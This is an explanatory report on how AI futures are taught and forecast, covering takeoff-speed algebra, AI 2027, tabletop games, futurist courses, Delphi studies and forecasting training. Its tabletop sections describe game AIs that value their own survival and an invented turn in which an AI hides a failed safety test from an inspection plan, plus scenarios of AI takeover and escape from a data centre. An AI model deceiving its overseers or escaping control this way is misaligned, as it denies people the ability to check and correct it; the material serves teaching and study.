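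In April 2026, the forecasts moved earlier again. Kokotajlo changed his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland changed his from early 2032 to mid-2030, mostly because of faster progress on METR's tasks. The team had moved to later dates mostly because it corrected its own model, and it moved back mainly in response to new evidence. These revisions suggest that the team is willing to change its mind, but also that any single release is fairly imprecise.

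### When software improves itself

Takeoff depends on what happens once AI systems do AI research. Better software makes these AI researchers more productive, which speeds up the next improvement. But researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, which slows later improvements. Students can use a little algebra to work out which effect is stronger.

Let *S* be the level of software, so that when *S* doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful AI work. Let *R* be all the research anyone has done so far, and suppose that

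*S* = *R*^*r*

The exponent *r* is the number of times software doubles whenever cumulative research doubles. To double *S*, researchers must multiply *R* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling of software takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last. Suppose also that AI does all the research and that computing power is fixed, so that research effort is proportional to *S*. Then at every stage of the new doubling, effort is twice what it was at the same stage of the previous one. The new doubling therefore takes

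2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*)

times as long as the last. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research, and with twice the effort it takes 0.89 times as long. If *r* is 0.7, it needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long. The dividing line is *r* = 1.

The difference looks small at first and soon becomes enormous. Suppose the first doubling takes three months:

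| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Five doublings (32 times better) | Ten doublings (about 1,000 times better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 12 months | 19 months |
| 1.0 | Equally long | 15 months | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 30 months | 13 years |

With *r* at 1.2, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into about 27 months. That is impossible, so the formula must break down before then, but it doesn't show at what point. The bottom row shows that even when the feedback weakens, software becomes 32 times better in two and a half years, provided that the first doubling is quick. Redwood Research summarises one of its week 1 readings similarly, saying that full automation would probably bring a large speed-up even without a software-only singularity.

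The result now depends on *r*, which the published models estimate differently. Forethought's model, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, starts with how much less computing power AI needs over time to reach the same performance. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson and Houlden then raise their estimate because new software also gives AI new abilities, and they express the gains as extra parallel workers. The AI Futures Project thinks research taste is a more natural unit. When researchers have to share the same chips, adding a thousand mediocre ones won't help much, but a researcher who picks better experiments gets more out of each one.

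The AI Futures Project's newer model gives a less explosive result than its AI 2027 model. The AI 2027 model used an *r* of 2.77 at some points and 1.56 at others, which makes each doubling take 0.64 or 0.78 times as long as the last. In the newer model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only research taste is improving. But doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations. The newer model also lets computing power grow during takeoff, so AI can keep improving quickly even when the feedback alone would fade.

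Epoch AI's article *Do the returns to software R&D point towards a singularity?*, which is optional reading on Redwood's list, is about essentially this exponent. Epoch also wrote the code for an earlier model by Davidson, with a playground where visitors can enter their own parameters, as described in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson estimated how much effective compute AGI would need and how much more it takes to automate all research tasks than to automate the first fifth of them. With his original settings, AGI arrived in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and the AI Futures Project says that updated inputs bring the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch's later model, GATE, includes the wider economy, so it can represent AI earning money that pays for more chips.

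### What bottlenecks would change

The derivation above assumed that doubling AI labour doubles research effort. But experiments also need computing power, and if that is fixed, each extra researcher adds less. If research effort grows only as *S*^*a*, where *a* is below 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − *a*) times as long as the last, so doublings speed up only if *a* × *r* is greater than 1. With *r* at 1.2, lowering *a* from 1 to 0.5 raises the multiplier from 0.89 to 1.26, so doublings slow down instead of speeding up. A student therefore needs estimates of both *r* and *a* to forecast takeoff.

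Plausible values of *a* may be well below 0.5. The ranges in Kwa's model imply an exponent on labour of roughly 0.1 to 0.35. At 0.25, a hundredfold increase in research labour with no extra chips would only about triple research output.

Tasks that AI can't do are another bottleneck. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work almost instantly and people do the rest, research labour speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). Automating 90% of the work makes it ten times faster, however fast the AI is, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times faster. Kwa used this rule in his model, which has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. He also assumed that AI never automates all research and that time horizons never grow superexponentially. Even so, his median date for automating more than 99% of AI research was in 2032, because both computing power and software keep growing quickly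 in his model.

Kwa goes further and suspects that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That seems too strong, given that he spent about 15 hours on the model and calls its parameters "basically educated guesses". He also doubts that anyone could test it on past data, because AI automated so little research before 2025. Agreement between a simple model and a complicated one is some evidence that the complications don't matter much, but the two share many inputs.

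Some delays affect even fully automated research. A company has to train a new model before it can benefit from a better training method, and the AI Futures Project left this delay out of its forecasting model until August 2026. Adding it made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also gives a 25% chance that some unknown series of steps, which can't be done in parallel, would stretch takeoff to at least six months. The forecasting model also leaves out AI that designs and builds more chips, which would speed takeoff up. Mainly for that reason, in December Lifland put the chance of getting from the Automated Coder to ASI within three years at 60%, up from the model's 43%.

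METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, Infobae reports. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with wide uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. It saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had changed its view on this several times and had little confidence in the conclusion.

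The assessment is most useful to a student for setting the present speed-up. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI now adds about four-fifths of the old pace. But she can't use it to estimate *r*, because neither condition of the derivation holds yet. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mostly as an assistant, and the company's supply of computing power hasn't stayed constant.

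## How are scenarios and tabletop exercises taught?

A student can use a takeoff model to estimate how many months will separate one AI milestone from the next, but not what companies and governments will do in those months. Scenario writers try to work that out in writing, while players in a tabletop exercise act it out, each making decisions for a company, a government or an AI. The AI Futures Project does both and drew on its exercises when writing *AI 2027*, which it published in April 2025.

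### Writing one period at a time

A scenario forecaster starts from the present and describes the next few months in detail. She then asks what each important actor would do in response and uses the answers as the starting point for the next period.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a good example of how one period leads to another. In early 2026, the fictional company OpenBrain uses its model Agent-1 to speed up its work on algorithms by 50%, making a week and a half's progress each week. This gives China, whose leading AI company is about six months behind, a reason to steal Agent-1, which would speed up Chinese research by nearly as much. But OpenBrain would notice a theft and tighten its security, so China may get only one chance. By mid-2026, China's leaders have to decide whether to steal Agent-1 now or wait for a better model. A student could get the 50% by extrapolating a trend,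 but she would have to think about China's position to foresee this decision.

The team wrote the story up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until it reached an ending. It then scrapped the draft and started over. Kokotajlo describes other revisions in Jasmine Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction*. He thinks an early draft had California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, becoming law, which didn't happen. The team asked think-tank researchers and congressional staff in Washington about political events, but nobody knew what would happen, so it went with its best guess. In the story, J. D. Vance wins the 2028 presidential election, but Kokotajlo isn't confident that Vance will run.

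More than 100 people commented on the draft of December 2024, and the team ran about 25 tabletop exercises. When the writers reached the most turbulent part of the story, set in 2027, they stopped to play several games and took ideas from them. In one game, players had their AIs build a reliable lie detector. American and Chinese leaders could then question each other daily about treaty violations, which made a treaty much easier to agree on. But the president also used the device to test his own officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says the team hadn't thought about lie detectors before that game.

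The two endings split after OpenBrain finds that its best model is misaligned. The team first wrote the "race" ending, in which OpenBrain carries on and AI eventually takes over. It then wrote the "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, though it doesn't recommend that outcome either. According to Astral Codex Ten, if developers align AI, power goes by default to a double-digit number of technology oligarchs and members of the US executive branch.

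The team considered its forecast much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, when AI would speed up its own development and trends would become a poor guide. It thought AI progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

### What beginners and fellows write

*AI 2027* took five people more than half a year of full-time work, but a beginner can try the method in an afternoon. In exercises that Kokotajlo's team has run, participants spend three hours writing a scenario and another hour reading each other's. At one session, the organisers taped the scenarios to a wall in order of how fast AI progressed in them. Two writers can look for the date when their scenarios diverge, so that they know roughly when they'll find out who was right. For example, they might agree about the next three years, after which one expects an intelligence explosion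 (rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research) and the other expects AI to change the economy gradually.

Beginners sometimes write stories instead of forecasts. At the AI Impacts workshop where Kokotajlo started, some people wrote about a day in a character's life rather than a dated series of events. A scenario forecaster should choose what she thinks is most likely at each step, while a novelist can choose events because they are entertaining or make a point.

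The AI Futures Project also held a contest for alternative scenarios, which drew about 15 entries. In one, life was normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacked its way out of a data centre and took over. In another, a speech by the Pope led to global governance. Kokotajlo marked both down as implausible, though he didn't rule either out. He also wants a scenario to be easy to read, to be coherent, and to cover the whole period without leaving important questions unanswered. He admits that marking is a matter of judgement.

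In the AI Futures Project's stream at MATS, a fellow who writes a branch of *AI 2027* keeps the original story up to a chosen point, changes one or more important assumptions, and works out what follows. Veld did this when he gave OpenBrain two close rivals. The fellow meets her mentors every week and can message them in between. For winter 2026, MATS suggested that a branch could include either a detailed account of how a particular threat would unfold or a "theory of victory", an account of how things could go well. Starting from *AI 2027* saves the fellow from forecasting computing power herself, but she inherits any mistakes in the original forecast.

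### How the AI Futures Project's exercise works

The project lets other groups run its tabletop exercise and also offers to run it for them. Details vary, but a session goes roughly like this:

1. The facilitator describes the starting point. In the *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* hosted by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, it was January 2028, and a leading American company had just built an AI as good at coding as its best engineers.
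2. Each player takes a role. In Montréal, the roles were the US government, the company's leaders, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. Players are meant to act as the real actor would, given what it knows and wants.
3. Dice determine the AI's values. Steven Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI in a group of about a dozen and describes his roll in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. His AI wasn't evil, but if it had to choose between its own survival and doing right by humanity, it would choose survival.
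4. The group plays in turns of about 30 minutes, each covering one to three months. The AI becomes more capable as the game goes on.
5. The facilitator, known as "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rules on contested actions, rolling dice if the outcome is genuinely uncertain.

The Montréal session was planned to last three to four hours, but some sessions run past six. The debriefing seems to have no published questions, so what players discuss probably depends on the facilitator.

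Adler points out that a real superintelligence would probably make better plans than any of his. So a plan that defeats the AI player might still fail against a real superintelligence.

The starting assumptions can matter more than anything the players do. One person played two variants of the exercise. In the first, a competent US government that feared AI led an international pause, and the humans won easily. The second gave that competence and fear to China instead, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and little to offer an American government that was willing to accept the risk. It also had little time, since the game began about nine months before superintelligence. A student who played only the first variant might leave much too optimistic about pauses.

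### One turn, as an illustration

The following turn is invented and has only three roles. It covers March and April 2028. A rival company is about two months behind the leader.

| Role | What the player knows | What the player does |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive of the leading company | Her safety team has caught the AI hiding a failed test | Tells the president that the tests are mostly reassuring, and keeps using the AI for research |
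| US president | Only what the company and its AI tell him | Asks the AI to help draft an inspection plan |
| The AI | The dice have made it value its own survival above human interests | Drafts a plan that leaves out the test it failed |

The facilitator decides there is a one in three chance that someone on the safety team will leak the result. He rolls a die, with a one or a two meaning a leak, and gets a five, so nobody leaks it. The president ends the turn believing he has dealt with the problem.

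Suppose the person playing the president arrived thinking there was a 20% chance that the first very capable AI would be misaligned. He may well leave with the same estimate, but he has learned that all his information came from a company and an AI that both had reasons to mislead him, and that he needed his own inspectors before the crisis began. The person playing the chief executive has learned how easily a two-month lead can make a half-truth seem reasonable. Neither would have learned this by estimating a probability. But they can't tell from the game how likely a real president is to be in this position, and the facilitator made up the one-in-three figure on the spot.

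### Intelligence Rising

The best-documented game of this kind is Intelligence Rising, which began in July 2017 as role-play without fixed rules. Shahar Avin, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, devised it with two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Avin (2024) writes in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that the game grew directly out of his conclusion that role-play was an important method for studying AI's future. The designers added a full set of rules during a five-day workshop in 2019. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page, the game has five versions for different audiences, including an educational board game.

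*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules and the lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Usually, eight to 12 players form four teams, two representing states and two representing technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides which AI technologies to research. All teams commit to their choices before the facilitator resolves them together. The facilitator also tracks each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power.

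| | AI Futures Project's exercise | Intelligence Rising |
|---|---|---|
| Time covered by a turn | One to three months | Two years |
| Who controls the AI | A player | The team that builds it |
| How the game settles whether AI is safe | Dice set the AI's values, and the player acts on them | A dice roll when a team deploys the most advanced AI |
| What players aim for | To act realistically | To act realistically and meet their team's victory conditions |

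Players in the AI Futures Project's exercise can learn how a misaligned AI might deceive people, while Intelligence Rising is better for studying a long race between states and companies.

In the 43 games, agreements to slow down were rare, and when the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, usually at least one defected. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Teams often stole each other's research. The games that went well usually involved cooperation between states, and sometimes a pause before AGI.

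No team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, even though facilitators offered that choice in almost every game and many players already knew about the risks. This is limited evidence about real companies, because teams had only a few hours to meet their victory conditions and so may have had little reason to wait.

Other lessons were partly built into the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and they report that governments usually reacted too late. They also made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, to show players that it might surprise them. They later found that this pace was closer to reality than their own forecasts. Most players were from Europe and North America, so the observation that "China" tended to take safety seriously reflects how mostly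 Western players imagined China.

These lessons come from the reflections of three facilitators, who also designed the game and co-wrote the paper. They filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge these limitations and would like other teams to run their own games and compare results.

### Why more detail makes a story less likely

Each detail that a writer adds to a scenario makes it less probable, but often makes it more convincing. Suppose a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened:

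0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

A reader who finds every step likely may think the whole story will probably come true, when the chance that it will is only 33%. With ten such steps, that chance falls to 11%.

Explanations make this worse. "China steals an American company's best AI model" must be at least as probable as "China falls behind because it lacks chips, and steals an American company's best AI model", because whenever the second happens, so does the first. But the second can feel more likely because it includes a motive. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

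When Sun raised the objection, Kokotajlo accepted the arithmetic. He said the probability of events happening exactly as in *AI 2027* was "extremely small", but expected broad similarities. A story's outcome can also be more likely than the story itself, because other events can lead to the same outcome. Suppose the five steps lead to an AI takeover, and other routes would lead to one in 30% of the cases where the story doesn't happen. The total chance of a takeover is then 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.3, or about 53%. A critic who shows that the story is improbable therefore hasn't shown that a takeover is improbable. The story also covers only one route to a takeover, however plausible the writer makes it.

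Writing a scenario can also test whether ideas fit together. The AI Futures Project argues in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) that many policy proposals for AGI fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. Suppose a student favours a six-month pause in AI development. To write the scenario, she has to decide who checks that companies have stopped, what a company does if it was about to take the lead, and what happens in the seventh month. If she has no answer, she has found a gap in her plan, however unlikely the story is. Kokotajlo says he noticed while writing an unpublished scenario at OpenAI that once one company starts an intelligence explosion, its rivals have a new reason to call for safety rules, because they are no longer winning.

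This reply is a convincing defence of writing scenarios, but a weaker one of believing them. The writer controls everyone in the story, so she can make a favourite policy work by having other governments behave unusually well. Readers can also disagree about what is plausible. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* calls the race ending the only realistic path in the scenario and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. Having several people write branches from the same starting point should help, because readers can then see which assumptions lead to which outcomes.

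Kokotajlo is more worried that AI companies will use *AI 2027* to raise money or to justify cutting corners on safety by saying a rival might win. He thinks they would find other justifications without it, and that the public needs to know where AI may be heading. His reasoning is about published scenarios, and a student who writes one for practice doesn't have to publish it.

### Evidence on what participants learn

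There seems to be no published controlled study of what people learn from writing AI scenarios or playing these games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed large changes in some players' beliefs about AI. They thought players had become more open to the idea that AI could transform society, humbler about their plans, and better at understanding other actors' motives. They describe these as facilitators' impressions from during and just after the games. In 2025 they said a more rigorous study, using surveys and interviews, was under way.

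Players' accounts are mixed. Adler says his session changed how he thinks about AI risk. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* says that an hour and a half of a different game seemed to teach about as much as an AI Futures Project session of more than six hours. Its writer played both and wished the results depended less on rulings that facilitators had to make quickly.

A game can change players' minds without making their views more accurate. In Intelligence Rising, the designers set a fast pace of AI progress, and players came away more willing to believe in fast progress. That pace turned out to be fairly realistic, but a game with an unrealistic pace might have persuaded players just as much.

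## How do professional futurists teach people about AGI?

Professional futurists were teaching scenario writing long before *AI 2027*, mostly to people who plan for companies and governments. Their courses usually treat AI as one technology among many.

### Foresight degrees and the singularity

The University of Houston has run a master's programme in foresight, and the University of Advancing Technology in Tempe, Arizona, has offered a master's in emerging technologies. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor John M. Smart* describes the latter as a technology foresight degree. Smart's nonprofit, the Acceleration Studies Foundation, taught a course at each university. He started the website SingularityWatch in 1999, according to Edge's *John Smart*. He uses "the singularity" to mean increasingly general machine intelligence that surpasses people's.

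The undergraduate course began in Tempe in autumn 2007. The Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Foresight Education* describes its subject as four skills: creating, discovering, planning and benefiting from the future. Machine intelligence comes up mainly in the introduction, which suggests that around 2020 most people might speak to the web in sentences, and that software "twins" modelled on their owners' values might follow soon after.

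The Houston course, first taught in summer 2015, gave more space to AI. In the fourth of its six weekly units, students considered why and how fast trustworthy machine intelligence might emerge, and they could choose Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* as reading. During the course they skimmed three books and gave a five-minute talk, whereas Redwood's students have to produce forecasts. However, Smart's fifth unit covered things that are slowing down, such as population growth and the approval of new drugs, and Redwood's list includes few such topics.

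### Singularity University

Kurzweil founded a school with the space entrepreneur Peter Diamandis in September 2008. NASA leased it a site at the Ames Research Center in California (NASA, 2009). NASA's announcement listed the centre's director as one of the founders, but according to a later clarification, neither he nor any other NASA employee helped run the school. Google and the venture capital firm ePlanet Ventures were corporate founders, and ePlanet gave $250,000, according to SpaceRef's *Singularity University Launches Inaugural Summer Program at Moffett Field*. Diamandis also thanked a dozen individual backers in HuffPost (2009).

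The first summer programme started in June 2009 and lasted nine weeks. The school chose 40 students from more than 1,200 applicants and sorted them by expertise into ten tracks. Five students were experts in futures studies and forecasting, and three in AI and robotics. Kurzweil and fellow forecaster Paul Saffo chaired the forecasting track, according to an archived page titled *Singularity University*. But the school mostly presented AI as a tool. Scientific American's *Singularity University* quotes Kurzweil as saying that fast-improving information technologies could now help with problems such as disease and poverty.

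Singularity University began as a nonprofit. Higher Ed Dive reported that its leaders were planning in 2012 to turn it into a company, and it now describes itself as a for-profit benefit corporation, a kind of company with stated social aims. EdSurge's *Singularity University Raises $32M But Faces Uncertain Future and a Troubled Past* (2018) reports that Google had ended a $1.5 million annual grant that had paid for nearly half of one of the school's main programmes. The company laid off 14 people and put more effort into conferences and executive education.

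The company now calls itself Singularity, and its main product is a five-day course for up to 120 executives, founders and officials, at $15,900 each. A recent course opened with a session on recognising exponential growth. Participants later built an AI to see how its behaviour differed from what they had intended, and discussed which jobs AI threatens. Only one workshop was specifically about where AI is heading. The company's 2026 summit gives more attention to superintelligence, its advertised theme.

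Singularity bases its case for all this on a single figure. *Education for exponential times* promises 20,000 years of technological change in the next 100 years and credits Kurzweil with the calculation. Nobody can check this without a unit for a year's worth of change. METR's doubling times also have problems, but students can look up the tasks behind them and argue about whether the trend will last.

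### Five current courses

Futurists and policy organisations have recently offered several shorter courses on AI's future. The evidence that these courses ran is stronger for some than for others, because organisers often announce a course without reporting whether it took place.

| Course | Format | Did it run? |
|---|---|---|
| Millennium Project and partners, *Desafío IAG* | Talks about once a month from July 2025 | Yes; the organisers published slides and extended it into 2026 |
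| American University, AI Horizons | Four full days online in June 2026, $4,000 | Unclear |
| Institute for the Future, Three Horizons of AI | Three two-hour sessions online in June 2024, $950 | Unclear |
| Special Competitive Studies Project, The Future of AI | About an hour on Coursera | Yes; it is open to anyone with a subscription |
| Foresight Institute, Worldbuilding Hopeful Futures with AI | Free and self-paced on Udemy | Yes; learners have commented on it |

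*Desafío IAG* is mostly about ethics and governance. The Millennium Project's *International course on AGI challenge* (2025) lists three sessions on ethics, rights and the human being in an AI world, and one on being original to avoid becoming irrelevant. In September 2025 about a dozen speakers discussed the OECD's scenarios for AGI. The following month Jerome Glenn, who runs the Millennium Project, spoke on governing AGI. Glenn also chaired a panel of nine that wrote a report on the subject for former presidents of the UN General Assembly. The panel included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers to warn about the technology. The organisers introduced the panel's work in the opening slides, *Gobernanza de la transición hacia la inteligencia artificial general* (2025). Students could learn what some prominent people want governments to do about AGI, but none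 of the listed sessions is about estimating when it will arrive.

AI Horizons was aimed at leaders in industry and government. In an announcement that the futurist Victor Motti forwarded (*Jerome Glenn 2026 Strategic Foresight*), American University promised to teach them how AI systems are built and how to explore plausible futures for those systems and write a business plan for a future AI application. Jerome Glenn spoke at an information session in April, according to the Millennium Project's *Live session on Strategic Foresight and AI with Jerome Glenn* (2026), and the university advertised another with him in May. The university had set dates and opened enrolment, but there seems to be no public account of the June sessions. American University's *Professional & Continuing Education* doesn't list the programme among its featured courses.

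The Institute for the Future, a nonprofit in Palo Alto, California, divided its course *Three Horizons of AI* into sessions on AI today, the next five years, and the next ten years and beyond. Many futurists instead use the three horizons to describe patterns that overlap in time. The first is the present way of doing things, the second is a contested period of innovation, and the third is what may replace the present way. A school might still set essays (first horizon) while trying out AI tutors (second), and have one teacher who has given up fixed classes (third). The institute promised to teach six forecasting techniques for developing "provocative visions" with evidence from today. A student from the Berkeley course would hardly call this forecasting, since a vision can be provocative without being likely.

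The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organisation that works on technology and national security, covers AGI and superintelligence in three videos, three readings and one assignment. Its course *The Future of AI* asks learners to distinguish the timelines of AI agents, AGI and superintelligence, and to analyse how each could affect military power. Learners can pick up the terms in an hour, but that is probably too little time to form a view on any of the dates.

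The Foresight Institute's course teaches people to imagine a future worth having. *Worldbuilding Hopeful Futures with AI* describes the course's modules, each of which has a video, readings and an assignment in which learners build part of their own scenario. The lecturers include Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of Metaculus, and the economist Anton Korinek. In *Worldbuilding Hopeful AI Futures*, the institute told readers who already worry about AI that the course would probably teach them no new concepts. The institute wants to reach people outside technical fields, which few of the AI safety fellowships try to do.

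### How a Delphi study works

Students on the Berkeley course used a simple form of the Delphi method to combine their forecasts. Researchers at RAND developed the method in the 1950s, and a full study goes through several rounds:

1. A facilitator recruits experts and sends each of them the same questions.
2. The experts answer separately and give reasons.
3. The facilitator summarises the answers and arguments without names.
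4. The experts read the summary and answer again, often with new questions based on the last round.
5. The facilitator stops when the answers have mostly settled.

Anonymity makes it easier for junior researchers to contradict famous ones, and for famous ones to back down without embarrassment. But answers can also converge because people dislike being outliers. Suppose five experts predict that AGI will arrive in 2028, 2030, 2032, 2040 and 2060. If the last expert moves to 2045 after seeing the others' answers, the panel looks more united, but this is progress only if someone's argument persuaded her. The experts' written reasons therefore matter as much as their numbers.

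The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports a Delphi study without separate rounds. For six weeks in late 2023, participants could return to a website as often as they liked, read other people's comments and edit their own answers. The project listed participants in its report but did not attach their names to answers unless they signed them. Running the study without rounds saves time, but someone who answers on the first day and never comes back gets no feedback.

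The project had first collected the views of 55 AI leaders on 22 questions. It interviewed about 25 of them and documented the views of another 30, according to its *AGI Global Governance Study* (2023). For the Delphi study, it also recruited diplomats, lawyers, ethicists and futurists, largely through its own branches. In all, 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 of them answered at least one question.

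Participants rated possible features of a UN agency for AGI from one to ten. The most popular was the ability to turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules, which 70% rated nine or ten. One participant pointed out that an off switch could be triggered by mistake or used in an attack, and suggested turning off parts of the system instead. This comment is probably a more useful finding than the 70% figure.

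The study's results were less decisive on how to govern AGI worldwide. Participants judged five models, and the share who thought a model would be highly effective ranged only from 41% to 51%. The share was 42% for putting the most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centres, and 45% for letting AGI emerge without any owner, as the internet did. The ranking means little because the results are close and the participants were volunteers. The percentages also measure approval, not how likely governments are to adopt any of the models.

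### A futures wheel on one AI question

Glenn invented the futures wheel in 1972, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board*, and Singularity still teaches it to executives. A group writes an event in the middle of a page and puts its direct consequences in a ring around it. The group then writes the consequences of each of those in a second ring, and so on. Finally, it looks for consequences in different parts of the wheel that reinforce or contradict each other.

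Suppose an official in a country with no leading AI company asks what would follow if an American company announced that it no longer needed human researchers. Part of her wheel, which is invented, might look like this:

| First ring | Second ring | Third ring |
|---|---|---|
| Rival companies hurry to automate their research | They test new models less before release | After an accident, several countries ban the models |
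| The US government limits foreign access to the best models | Local companies switch to Chinese models that they can run themselves | The country needs more engineers to run them |
| School-leavers stop applying to study computer science | Universities close departments | The country has fewer engineers |

According to the last two rows, the country would need more engineers just as it was training fewer of them. The official might never have noticed this conflict if she had only estimated when AI will replace researchers. She can now ask whether to protect some university departments.

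However, the wheel gives every consequence the same prominence. If each one leads to three more, a wheel with three rings has 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 consequences. Suppose each has an even chance of happening if the one before it does, and can't happen otherwise. On average, about seven of the 39 will happen (1.5 + 2.25 + 3.4), and the official can't tell from the wheel which ones. Her shortage of engineers depends on six steps in two separate rows, so its chance is one in 64. Other events could also cause a shortage, so the true figure may well be higher.

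### Should futurists give probabilities?

Futurists have reasons for not giving probabilities. Singularity recruits leaders who know that the future "won't be an extension of the past", and if that is right, past cases are a poor source of probabilities. A figure of 1.6% can make a string of guesses look like a measurement. Futurists also want people to change the future. The Acceleration Studies Foundation tells students that their choices help to steer it, and a student who hears that a good outcome has a 20% chance may give up on it. Planners who know which future is most likely may prepare only for that one.

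Forecasters object that nobody can score the claims that remain. In its 2024 report, the Millennium Project wrote that many experts believed AGI "could" exist in three to five years. Those experts will seem to have been right if AGI exists by April 2029, but they won't have been wrong if it doesn't, because they said only that it could. Similarly, the Acceleration Studies Foundation suggested that most people might be speaking to the web by about 2020. Most people were still typing, but the word "might" means the claim wasn't wrong. A course built on such statements can't show a student that she is overconfident, whereas in Ornstein's class overconfidence worsens her Brier score and perhaps her grade.

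Some futurists do make specific predictions. Kurzweil has long predicted human-level AI by 2029, and one participant in the Delphi study gave a 90% chance of a "singularity event" within six years. The Millennium Project printed that estimate among the comments without defining the event, so even this forecast may be impossible to check.

Probabilities also matter for decisions. Suppose keeping the computer science departments open would cost the official's government $2 million, and a shortage of engineers would cost $100 million. Keeping them open is worthwhile on average if the chance of a shortage is above 2%. Even if she refuses to write down a number, by paying she is acting as though the chance is at least that high. A futurist could fairly answer that nobody can tell 1.6% from 5% here, and that she should look for something useful in every future, such as a cheap scheme for retraining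 engineers. That is good advice when such an option exists, but when it doesn't, and money spent preparing for AGI in five years can't be spent on anything else, she needs at least a rough idea of the odds.

The two kinds of training suit different people. Futurists mostly teach managers and officials, who often pay fees and want a better plan by the end of the week. MATS and Astra pay fellows to produce research that other specialists will criticise. Futurists' training is also judged by different standards. Singularity reports that 92% of attendees felt the course had helped their personal or professional development, which measures satisfaction. Existential Hope, the Foresight Institute programme behind the worldbuilding course, required entrants to a 2026 contest to complete the course first. It offered prizes for the best visuals and the most inspiring vision, but none for the most likely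 future.

Forecasters can't quickly score their predictions about AGI either, but they can score their predictions of intermediate events. Futurists could do this too without giving up their methods. In one Singularity workshop, participants already pick milestones to watch for in the news. The official could choose a few events that would show her wheel was coming true, such as a US limit on foreign access to AI models by the end of 2027, and write a probability beside each.

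## Does the training produce better forecasts of AI?

In randomised trials, less than an hour of training made people better at forecasting world politics. It is much harder to say whether courses and fellowships in AI futurism make people better at forecasting AI. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and tournaments, whose participants chose how much to learn about the subject.

### An hour of training

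Psychologists at the Good Judgment Project ran the trials on their own forecasters during a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The project was one of five university teams that competed to give the most accurate probabilities for events such as Russia testing an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe the first two years of the tournament, which covered 199 questions. In the first year they randomly assigned about 1,600 people to training in probability, training in scenarios, or no training. They also randomly assigned each person to work alone, to work alone but see others' forecasts, or to join a team of up to 25. The training took about 45 minutes. The probability group learned to look for reference classes,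 average several estimates and guard against overconfidence. The scenario group learned to imagine more possible outcomes, use decision trees, and check that the probabilities of rival outcomes didn't add up to more than 100%.

Both kinds of training improved accuracy that year, and probability training improved it more. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) followed individual forecasters for all four years, with 100 to 150 questions a year.

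| Year | Score without training | Score with training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% (probability), 11% (scenarios) |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These are Brier scores on the original scale, which runs from 0 to 2, so someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions gets 0.5, not the 0.25 they would get on the 0-to-1 scale. Going from 0.42 to 0.38 is about the same as putting 56% on the right answer every time instead of 54%. That gain is small but worthwhile for 45 minutes of training, and the trained forecasters were still ahead at the end of the year.

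Chang and colleagues counted only people who answered more than 30 questions. In the first year, this left 152 people without training but 119 and 113 in the two trained groups, so the training may have put off some less committed forecasters and made the trained groups look better. However, Mellers and colleagues kept nearly everyone in their analysis and still found a benefit. The team that designed the training also ran all four experiments, so the consistent results are weaker evidence than independent replications would be.

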